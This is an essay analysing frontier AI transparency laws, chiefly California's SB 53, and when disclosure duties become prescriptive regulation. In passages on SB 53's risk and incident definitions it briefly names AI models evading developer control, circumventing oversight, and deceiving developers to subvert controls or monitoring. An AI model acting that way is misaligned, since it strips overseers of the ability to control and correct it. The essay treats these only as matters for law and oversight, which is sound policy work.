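# Transparency mandates for frontier AI developers: what they should disclose, and when disclosure becomes prescriptive regulation

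## What disclosure duties are, and which AI developers owe them

Transparency mandates for frontier AI developers are laws that require companies that train the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office how they assess and manage severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025. The European Union imposes comparable duties alongside heavier ones, and a bill before Congress would create a federal version. Supporters present these laws as a mild form of regulation, in which the state learns what a company is doing but leaves the engineering to the company. That description is accurate only to the extent that the laws require companies to disclose what they do, rather than to take particular actions.

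Food law contains both disclosure mandates and substantive rules, which govern what a company does rather than what it reports. A rule that restaurant chains print the calories beside each dish is a disclosure mandate, because the chain may still sell a 2,000-calorie breakfast as long as customers can read the number. A rule that a dairy heat its milk to 72 degrees Celsius for 15 seconds is prescriptive, because it fixes the method. A limit on the bacteria in a gram of finished cheese is a performance standard, because the cheesemaker may choose how to meet it. Prescriptive rules and performance standards are clearly substantive. Management-based regulation, which might require a juice producer to write its own plan for preventing contamination and usually to follow it, is harder to classify, because the state compels the planning but the company decides what the plan says. Much of the argument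 about AI laws concerns this middle ground.

Whether a law is a disclosure mandate or prescriptive regulation depends on what a company must do to comply, not on the law's purpose, because disclosure laws are usually also meant to change conduct. Legislators who require calorie counts generally hope restaurants will offer lower-calorie food. *Targeted Transparency* (2022), a law review article, describes disclosure requirements on companies as an increasingly popular way to encourage good behaviour, from curbing pollution to making safer products.

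### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines the term by the amount of computation used in training. It covers anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. These are the additions and multiplications used to adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights. The figure is a total that includes later fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for California legislators, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, both mistakenly describe the unit as operations "per second", which would make it a speed. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand of them would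 take about four months.

The legislature then divided these companies by revenue. The demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's final text uses the same criterion.

It is uncertain how many companies this covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, GPT-4.5 from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25 and can also designate smaller models, so its rules cover the whole group. The count above 10^26, the American threshold, looks too low because it leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, whose restricted release in April 2026 did the most, by CSIS's own account, to revive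 the White House's concern about frontier safety. Outside estimates of computing power are a weak guide to who owes a legal duty, and the duty applies once a company begins a large enough training run, before outsiders have a model to estimate.

A revenue test also exempts a company that spends heavily but sells nothing. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, his proposal for a federal transparency law. Safe Superintelligence, Inc. intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence", and Ball thinks the public has an obvious interest in how it handles the risks. He would base the threshold on research spending instead.

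### What the documents contain

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Lawfare describes these as developers' frameworks for managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, also known by names such as "safety and security protocol" and "Responsible Scaling Policy". California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally, such as the model circumventing oversight. The developer must also comply with its framework, so the law already contains an element of management-based regulation.

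The statute defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms users in separate incidents falls outside the definition, even if it harms more than 50 people in total.

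Frontier developers publish the transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report gives basic product information: a website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, says how far third-party evaluators were involved, and lists the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

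Developers send incident reports to a government office. In California this is the Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The developer submits a short form giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. In California, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also qualifies, even if the only harm is property damage. The one category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

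### From voluntary commitments to statutes

Most of these documents began as promises. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and reporting, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish similar frameworks.

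The first serious attempt at a state law, California Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went much further. It counted as substantive because it would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and banned them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they disclosed about it. It would also have created a state board, required outside audits, imposed duties on operators of computing clusters, and set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for repeat offences. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

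Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards regardless of how a model was used. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. Later debate tends to treat the veto as a decision for disclosure and against rules of conduct, but the message does not support that reading.

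Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice, and their work shifted the focus to disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on June 17, 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies would have to publish information about their systems, backed up by third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events.

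Wiener's second bill followed that advice in part. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describes the law as building on the panel's recommendations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls it an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Legislators had found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently. The law adopted more of the "trust" half of the panel's formula than the "verify" half. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

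New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The final version ended up close to California's law and dropped the outside evaluations that an early draft had required. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires third-party evaluation. In the European Union, duties under the AI Act of 2024 began to apply to general-purpose models in 2025. Disclosure is only one part of that regime, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, mitigate risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply.

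Representative Jay Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, on July 23, 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

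CSIS concludes from this history that the heaviest proposals failed and that modest ones, close to existing industry practice, became law. That is fair up to the end of 2025, but Illinois's evaluations and the audits in the federal bill suggest that some legislators no longer think disclosure is enough.

### Two opposing worries

Ball wants disclosure to be compulsory. He thinks frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, that nobody knows how far the danger will go, and that this justifies modest action. He expects that government instructions on how to mitigate the risks would cause more problems than they solve. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reposted the proposal as *Be It Enacted*, dated October 2, 2025.

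The proposal would also displace state transparency laws. A reply in the comments on Hyperdimensional defends this, and it is very probably Ball's own, since the writer speaks as the proposal's author ("I am following tradition"). He argues that conflicting state mandates would be a poor outcome, and that badly designed transparency can become "extremely burdensome or even a form of prescriptive regulation". Under many climate transparency laws, he writes, companies in effect had to report how many megawatts of fossil fuel energy they had replaced with solar that year.

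A company can legally and truthfully answer such a question with "none", a null answer, meaning that it does not do the thing in question. But it then has to publicly report zero for an action the legislature evidently wanted, which gives it a reason to take that action the next year, whether or not it is the best way to cut emissions. The reply names no statute, and the question reads more like a caricature of a reporting form than a quotation from one. It describes one way reporting could steer conduct, but doesn't establish how often climate laws have worked that way.

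Ball's own alternative includes more than disclosure. His summary would have developers disclose their approach to evaluating and mitigating risks, but a few paragraphs later he says the law should require them to evaluate and mitigate those risks and then tell the public how. The second version is a duty to act, even if the company chooses the means. Others apply the word "burdensome" to much lighter rules than he does. The New Republic reported that a draft executive order from the Trump administration used it to describe SB 53, the law on which Ball modelled his safety disclosures.

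The opposite worry is that a company can disclose everything without changing what it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises this concern in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which calls the California law a good first step but objects to making it the national ceiling. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It sets no minimum for those commitments and gives no agency the power to respond to an emergency. A developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the statute to reduce it. The governor's own panel offers some support for the group's position. It wrote that transparency alone is insufficient and pointed to the tobacco companies, which distorted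 public understanding despite the available evidence.

A developer that promises mitigation in its framework is bound by that promise, and one that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But ARI is right that nothing obliges a developer to make the promise. A company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

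Ball thinks a law that accepts that null answer leaves engineering decisions with engineers, while the advocacy group considers this acceptance the law's main defect. Rejecting null answers would require setting a minimum, which is a substantive rule. Accepting them is reasonable only if somebody outside the company, such as a customer, an insurer or a legislator, reads the answer and imposes consequences on the company for it. Bhumika Nebhnani, a public policy student at Georgetown, says the success of California's approach depends on whether disclosure serves as a beginning or a ceiling. In SB 53 itself, the legislature found that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, but it enacted no general duty to take it.

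## Theory: how a duty to report can come to dictate conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen disclosure policies to find out when readers act on what companies disclose. It uses the term "targeted transparency" for laws that make organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices to reach a specific goal, such as fewer cases of food poisoning. Targeted transparency leaves readers to decide how to act on those facts, unlike warning labels, which give instructions.

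### How publishing a fact changes behaviour

Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in their windows a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere. The owner notices the empty tables, connects them with the grade and cleans the kitchen. Fung and colleagues call this the action cycle, and it can fail at any step. Shoppers may ignore the nutrition label on a packet of cookies, or they may respond to it by switching to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which doesn't make them healthier.

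For readers' reactions to change a company's conduct, the information has to matter to them, reach them while they are deciding, and make sense to them. The company then has to notice how they react, understand why, and care. Of the eight American policies that Fung and colleagues examined most closely, only restaurant grades and company accounts did well with both readers and companies. The rule that large employers give sixty days' notice of mass layoffs did badly, because employers usually make the decision long before they post the notice, and protests come too late to change it.

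The loop looks weak for frontier AI. Most of the people whom an AI-assisted biological weapon might kill are not the developer's customers, so they cannot respond by refusing to buy. The likely readers of a safety framework are researchers, journalists, insurers, investors and legislators. There is some precedent for relying on such intermediaries. Few mortgage applicants look at the lending data that American banks must publish, but community groups used the data to document racial discrimination and press banks to change. Bank executives paid most attention when they wanted to merge with another bank, because they then had to satisfy a separate law on lending to local communities. The data were effective partly because this substantive rule gave the groups bargaining power.

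Disclosure can also change a company before any reader reacts. Managers may anticipate bad publicity, or they may learn something from gathering the data. When a federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, many companies had to set up systems to measure these emissions and add them up for the first time. Some chief executives said that having to sign the reports made them focus on the total.

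In all these cases the law requires nothing more of the company once it has published. A pollution standard sets an acceptable level for a factory, whereas under a disclosure law the factory has to guess what is acceptable from other people's reactions. Fung and colleagues write that under disclosure, readers and companies are both "free to take no action at all". *Targeting Transparency*, a later work by Weil, Graham and Fung, observes that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Frontier AI is plausibly such a case, since legislators could not set a maximum level of danger without an accepted way to measure it.

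### Why mandates disappoint and keep growing

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are much more pessimistic. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and argued that mandated disclosure regularly fails. It works only if legislators choose the right facts, companies supply them usefully, and readers understand and use them, and they think all three rarely happen together. For instance, the warning that American police read to suspects averages 96 words, but one researcher they cite puts the limit of what a listener can process below 75. They also describe an "accumulation problem", in which legislators consider each disclosure separately but readers have to cope with all of them at once.

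The 2010 article concedes that disclosure fails regularly but not inevitably. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) drops that qualification and says disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". Fung and colleagues, who started as sceptics, concluded that some policies were costly failures and others were clearly effective. The two sides disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly discuss ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a loan or an operation. A safety framework is more like a set of company accounts, because many of its readers are professionals whose job is to read such documents. The argument about inattentive readers therefore applies only weakly to frontier AI.

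Their account of legislators applies much better. Stories of people who were harmed create pressure for new rules, but no comparable stories create pressure to repeal them. A disclosure duty costs the government almost nothing. When a mandate fails, its supporters conclude that it required too little, because they can always imagine a reader who would have been helped by one more fact. Mandates therefore "tend to grow and rarely shrink". Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve over time. Both can be true, since a form can get longer while becoming less useful.

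A disclosure mandate doesn't become prescriptive just by getting longer. A form with a hundred questions takes staff time, but if a company may lawfully answer "no" to every one, its conduct remains free. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) complain that disclosure drives out better regulation, not that it leads to regulation. They urge policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what would help. Their work offers more support for the view that disclosure protects nobody than for the fear that it will lead to prescriptive rules.

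Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, apply this literature to laws that make AI developers describe their training data. They identify three gaps:

- The specification gap lies between a law's goal and the facts it asks for. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data needs a way to search the dataset, but current laws require only general descriptions of it.
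- The enforcement gap lies between what a law requires and what anyone checks. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. It and the Department of Agriculture later gave up checking labels by random sampling.
- The impact gap lies between publishing information and any change in what developers do or the public understands.

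The obvious ways to close these gaps make disclosure more intrusive. Closing the specification gap means asking for more exact information, which the company may first have to produce, and closing the enforcement gap means letting outsiders inspect the company's work. Legislators who try to fix weak disclosure will therefore be drawn towards the measures that worry critics of strong disclosure.

### When the state tells a company to plan

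Management-based regulation falls between disclosure and prescription. Coglianese and Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2001) that it shifts discretion from the regulator to the company, but the government provides general guidelines by which the company's management "will be judged". A juice producer, for example, writes its own plan, and an inspector decides whether the plan is good enough.

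The company can lose its discretion again through the inspector's judgement. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) concludes that this approach entangles government and business far more than other forms of regulation do. Regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and it is unclear what counts as "good management". *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* (Coglianese and Nash) describes the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether they do so adequately.

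A law that makes a company publish and follow a plan, but lets nobody reject the plan as inadequate, is a weaker version of this model. California's SB 53 comes close to that description.

### Routes from telling to acting

A reporting duty can influence what a company does in at least seven ways, and a single law may combine several of them.

The mildest form is a question that presupposes an activity, as in Dean Ball's example of the megawatts replaced by solar power. An AI law might ask "How many people work on your biosecurity team?", which assumes there is a team. Asking "Do you have a biosecurity team, and if not, how do you handle these risks?" removes most of the pressure to have one.

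A law goes much further when it makes it unlawful to answer that nothing was done, because the duty to report then includes a duty to act. Suppose a form has the instruction "Describe the tests you ran" and the agency treats an empty box as a failure to file. The developer must then run a test to have something to describe, even if no customer or journalist ever reads the form.

If the law specifies how to calculate a figure, the company must collect the data that the calculation needs, even if it runs its business on different data. Managers and their competitors then see that figure every year, which gives managers a reason to improve it even where some other measure would better reflect the danger.

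Some laws require a company to follow what it has published. This is less restrictive than an instruction from the state because the company writes its own rule, but the company must then change the document before it can change its practice. Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer's lawyers will prefer "we may conduct evaluations where appropriate" to "we will test every model for two weeks before release", because the company could be found in breach only of the second.

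An auditor or regulator may have the power to judge whether a company's answers are adequate. Checking that a developer ran the tests it described only verifies its report, but deciding that it should have run more tests regulates its conduct. Once an agency has rejected one company's plan and accepted another's, cautious companies will copy the accepted plan, and it becomes a rule that no legislator wrote. Vague wording can have the same effect, because a duty to describe tests "in sufficient detail" leaves somebody to decide later what was sufficient. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that companies that fear enforcement respond to vague duties by disclosing too much, like a doctor who recites all of aspirin's more than twenty listed side effects.

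A legislature may also let an agency add items to the form. The form doesn't change at first, but the growth that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe becomes easier because adding a question no longer requires a legislative vote. An agency that can only ask for more facts has much less control over developers than one that can also decide what the facts must show.

Finally, publicity may punish some truthful answers. Disclosure is supposed to work this way, but the punishment doesn't always improve conduct, and it can lead developers to stay silent when silence costs them less. Shen and colleagues give the example of California's training data law, AB 2013. A developer that admits to using copyrighted works may invite a lawsuit over them, while failing to disclose carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers might rationally choose to break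 the disclosure law.

### One question asked in six ways

The following example and its statutory wordings are invented. A legislature is worried that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, so its staff draft six versions of a duty. "Test T" is a fixed set of questions about dangerous biology, and a higher score means a more dangerous model.

| Wording | What the developer remains free to do | Is a null answer lawful? |
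|---|---|---|
| "Publish any policy you have on testing models for help with biological weapons." | Have no policy, run no tests, and say nothing | Yes. A developer with no policy has nothing to publish |
| "State whether you test models for help with biological weapons and, if so, how." | Run no tests, or test in any way it likes | Yes, but it must say publicly "we do not test" |
| "Write, publish and follow a policy on testing models for help with biological weapons." | Put anything in the policy, including a decision not to test | Partly. It may decline to test, but it may not decline to write a policy |
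| "Test each new model for help with biological weapons and publish the result." | Choose the test, and release the model whatever the result | No |
| "Run Test T on each new model and publish the score." | Release the model whatever the score, and run other tests as well | No |
| "Keep each model's score on Test T below 20 per cent." | Choose how to keep the score down | No, and a truthful score of 25 per cent is also unlawful |

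The biggest change comes when the law requires developers to disclose a test result instead of a policy. Until then, a developer that considers the risk imaginary can say so and spend nothing on testing. Once a result is required, the developer has to test, although it could comply by asking the model three easy questions and publishing the answers. A legislator can close this loophole by naming the test, as the fifth wording does, or by letting an official decide whether the developer's own test was good enough.

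The official's power can matter more than the order of the table suggests. If the legislature changes "a policy on testing" to "an adequate policy on testing", a developer that writes "we will not test" would probably break the law, and whoever interprets "adequate" would decide how much testing it must do. The duty to write a plan may then demand more than a duty to run a test and publish the score.

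The last row is a performance standard. It does not require publication, since a developer could comply by showing its score privately to an inspector. The developer can still choose how to respond, but it can no longer decide that a score of 25 per cent is acceptable. It might remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or abandon the model.

### Where the null-answer test runs out

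The test of whether a null answer is lawful works well for questions about activities, such as whether a developer tests for biological risks, but badly for questions about properties. Every restaurant meal has calories, so a chain can't truthfully answer "none", even if it has never counted them. If applied mechanically, the test would wrongly classify calorie labeling requirements as substantive rules.

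For a property, the better questions are whether every truthful value is lawful and how much work the company must do to find the value. A calorie-label mandate dictates little conduct, because any truthful number is lawful and counting calories takes little work compared with running a kitchen. A duty to publish a score on Test T also accepts any truthful number, but testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself a large part of AI safety work. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists model evaluations among nine safety practices, separately from reporting. A law that orders a developer to run a test and publish the score therefore prescribes one safety practice, while leaving the developer free to decide what to do about the result. Such a law is both a disclosure mandate and a prescriptive rule, and choosing between the labels doesn't settle whether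 it is a good idea.

Detailed wording is a poor guide to whether a law prescribes conduct. A requirement to "publish the name and date of every test you ran" is precise, but a developer that ran no tests can comply by saying so. The principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from Schuett and colleagues, is vague but governs what companies build.

Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty, but they adapt less well, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

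Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last two are compatible, since someone who cannot design a bridge may still spot a bad one. But an official who understands little about AI might approve whatever sounds professional, or reject a good approach because it is unfamiliar. They call for building up regulators' capacity urgently, and the case for letting officials judge adequacy depends heavily on whether that happens.

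### Comparable numbers and free statements

Developers keep the most freedom when they describe their safety work in their own words. They can explain an unusual method, drop a test that has stopped being informative, and report a danger that nobody thought to put on a form. But such statements can be almost impossible to disprove. "We test extensively for biological risks" would be hard to call false even if the developer spent only an afternoon on it. Readers also can't tell whether a company that tests "extensively" does more than one that tests "rigorously".

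A fixed metric solves this problem, but companies can then improve the reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. American factories report toxic releases in pounds, and the law doesn't require them to say how poisonous each chemical is. A factory that replaced 100 pounds of a mild chemical with 10 pounds of a far more poisonous one would report a 90 per cent drop but might do more harm. Companies may also choose how to estimate their releases, and Fung and colleagues report that changing methods sometimes produced a sudden fall in reported releases without a matching fall in pollution. They also cite a study of quarterly company earnings that found almost no small losses compared with the number of small profits. Investors dislike even trivial losses, so companies had used their accounting choices to avoid reporting them.

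A mandatory biology test for AI models would invite similar behaviour. A developer could train its model to refuse the questions on Test T while leaving it just as helpful to someone who phrased them differently. On a test where a high score is desirable, the developer could include the answers in the training data. Shen and colleagues point out that overlap between test and training data undermines an evaluation and is difficult for outsiders to verify. Even an honest developer would have reason to assign its best people to Test T rather than to a danger the test doesn't cover.

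*Sunlight Solution*, The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, lists the book's conditions for successful disclosure, one of which is that people could generally agree on how to measure performance. Hygiene inspectors can agree on what a dirty kitchen looks like. If experts cannot similarly agree on what a dangerous model looks like, a law that requires one particular metric gives readers numbers they can compare but whose meaning is doubtful.

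A law can avoid some of this by letting developers choose their own methods but requiring them to report precisely what they did. A developer would name the test, state how many questions it contained and who ran it, and publish the score. If the report were false, an employee or auditor could show that it was, although readers still couldn't rank companies that used different tests.

### Which tests carry most weight

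No single test can classify every law, because a duty to report can come to dictate conduct through different people. The official who reviews a developer's report may find an answer of "none" unacceptable even if the law permits it. A law may also allow any score but require months of work to produce one.

A company with a duty to report still decides how to behave if the law accepts every truthful answer, including "we do not do this", and nobody has the power to reject a truthful answer as not good enough. These two conditions deserve the most weight. If either fails, the state has taken over at least part of the decision about how to behave, even if the statute is called a transparency law.

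The work a company must do to produce an answer comes next in importance, and it matters more when that work is itself a safety practice, such as testing. A duty to follow a published plan should count for less as long as the company is free to write and revise the plan. How much an agency's power to add reporting items should count depends on whether the agency may demand only new facts or may also set minimum results.

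Publicity should count least in deciding whether a law is prescriptive. It can hurt a company more than a fine would, but the pressure comes from readers, who may disagree with the legislature about what is bad, and disclosure would have little purpose without it. Legislators still choose which questions to ask, and therefore what a company must admit it has not done. They can soften this effect by letting the company explain its answers. A developer that reports only a zero under "biological tests run" looks negligent, but if it can add that its model only generates music, readers can judge whether it had good reason not to test.

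## The text of the state laws: which clauses ask for information and which require conduct

California named SB 53 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic, one of the developers it covers, supported the bill in a letter praising its "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed SB 1047. The letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Among the bill's requirements, Anthropic also lists fines for companies that break the commitments in their safety frameworks, which punish conduct rather than a failure to disclose. The "transparency" label therefore needs to be checked against each clause, according to whether the clause makes a developer tell (give information), plan (write down how it will control a risk) or act (do anything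 else).

### The safety framework

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, whose central clause requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Only the duty to publish is about disclosure. Writing the framework is planning, and implementing and complying with it are conduct. The bill's official summary omits compliance and lists only the other three duties, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the law is less demanding than it is.

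Suppose a developer's framework promises that no more than 40 employees will be able to copy a model's weights. If a 41st employee gets access, the developer has broken California law and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, even though the legislature set no limit on access. If the developer had promised only to restrict access "to staff who need it", the attorney general would have to argue about who needs it.

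The company can also raise the limit to 60. It must publish a justification with the change, but the law gives nobody the power to reject that justification. The company must also review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate".

It is less clear whether a company may promise nothing at all. John Bennett, the committee's analyst, thought the bill lenient on this point. Bennett (2025) wrote in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* that an early version "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. The committee's September analysis repeats the phrase. "Whether" implies that a developer may say it does not handle them, and none of the ten topics that a framework must cover has a minimum standard.

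The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page saying that the company has no protocols doesn't obviously fit that definition. The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant" document, and courts must interpret the act liberally to further its purposes. A developer could probably say safely that it uses no outside assessors, since that is only one of the ten topics. If it answered "none" to all ten, it would risk a lawsuit in which a judge would have to decide whether the document was a framework at all.

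In SB 53, the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a company has to describe and report. A court can evaluate whether the company kept its own promises, but the statute contains no general standard of care to apply to a company that promised little. Brookings therefore overstates the law when it writes that the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. A duty of care is an obligation to be reasonably careful, regardless of what one has promised.

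### Reports to the public and the state

The transparency report that accompanies a new model is almost entirely a disclosure requirement. A developer may publish it on the day of release, without giving outsiders time to object first. The requirement applies only when the developer makes the model available for others to use, so a company that uses a model only internally, or shares it only with outside testers, does not have to publish a report.

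Large developers must summarise the risk assessments they conducted "pursuant to" their frameworks, so the report clause creates no separate duty to test. A developer has to run and summarise only the tests its framework promises. Large developers must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, and may lawfully report that none were.

Large developers must report risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. The office must protect the summaries and show them only to staff with a specific need to know, but the statute doesn't require anyone there to read them. The office must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government,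 but neither provision mentions the internal-use summaries. This gap is strange because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these assessments particularly important, reasoning that the worst risks may emerge well before a model's release.

All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The statute partly addresses this objection by letting developers amend their reports. A bigger weakness is that the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by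 not monitoring its models for incidents.

From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, the office may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so it doesn't protect a sincere but careless claim. This clause belongs with those that ask for information, because it leaves a developer free to run its business as it likes and to say anything true about it.

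Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so the full version may remain private unless a lawsuit or another law compels the company to disclose it.

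### Duties to employees, and penalties

The whistleblower rules are the most prescriptive part of SB 53. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These clauses all require conduct, but they govern how a company treats its staff rather than how it builds models.

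The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors in September 2025, which left outside testers and auditors unprotected. But if an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

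These employees are very important to enforcement because the act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing the law, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The act does let companies design their own practices, but the report overstates the government's power to verify claims. Officials can receive submissions, must review some of them, and can sue.

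Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic release reports, report incidents and make truthful statements, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. If Safe Superintelligence, the company that Dean Ball worried about, trained a model above the threshold while earning nothing, it could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under this act. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The trade groups called that excessive for a possible paperwork error. The statute bases the amount on the severity of the violation, so a fine that large for a paperwork error should be unlikely.

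### What legislators added and removed in 2025

SB 53 kept the same author and basic design through two rounds of changes in the summer of 2025, so its drafts show fairly clearly which duties legislators were willing to give up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill in July, and further amendments in early September narrowed it to meet the opposition's concerns.

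SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The July version of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, and the committee stressed that they did not need to have the ability. The question also applied only to models the developer still controlled, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Both features made this an unusually fair disclosure question, but legislators removed it. The enacted law requires developers to describe how they approach identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, which they can do without mentioning shutdown.

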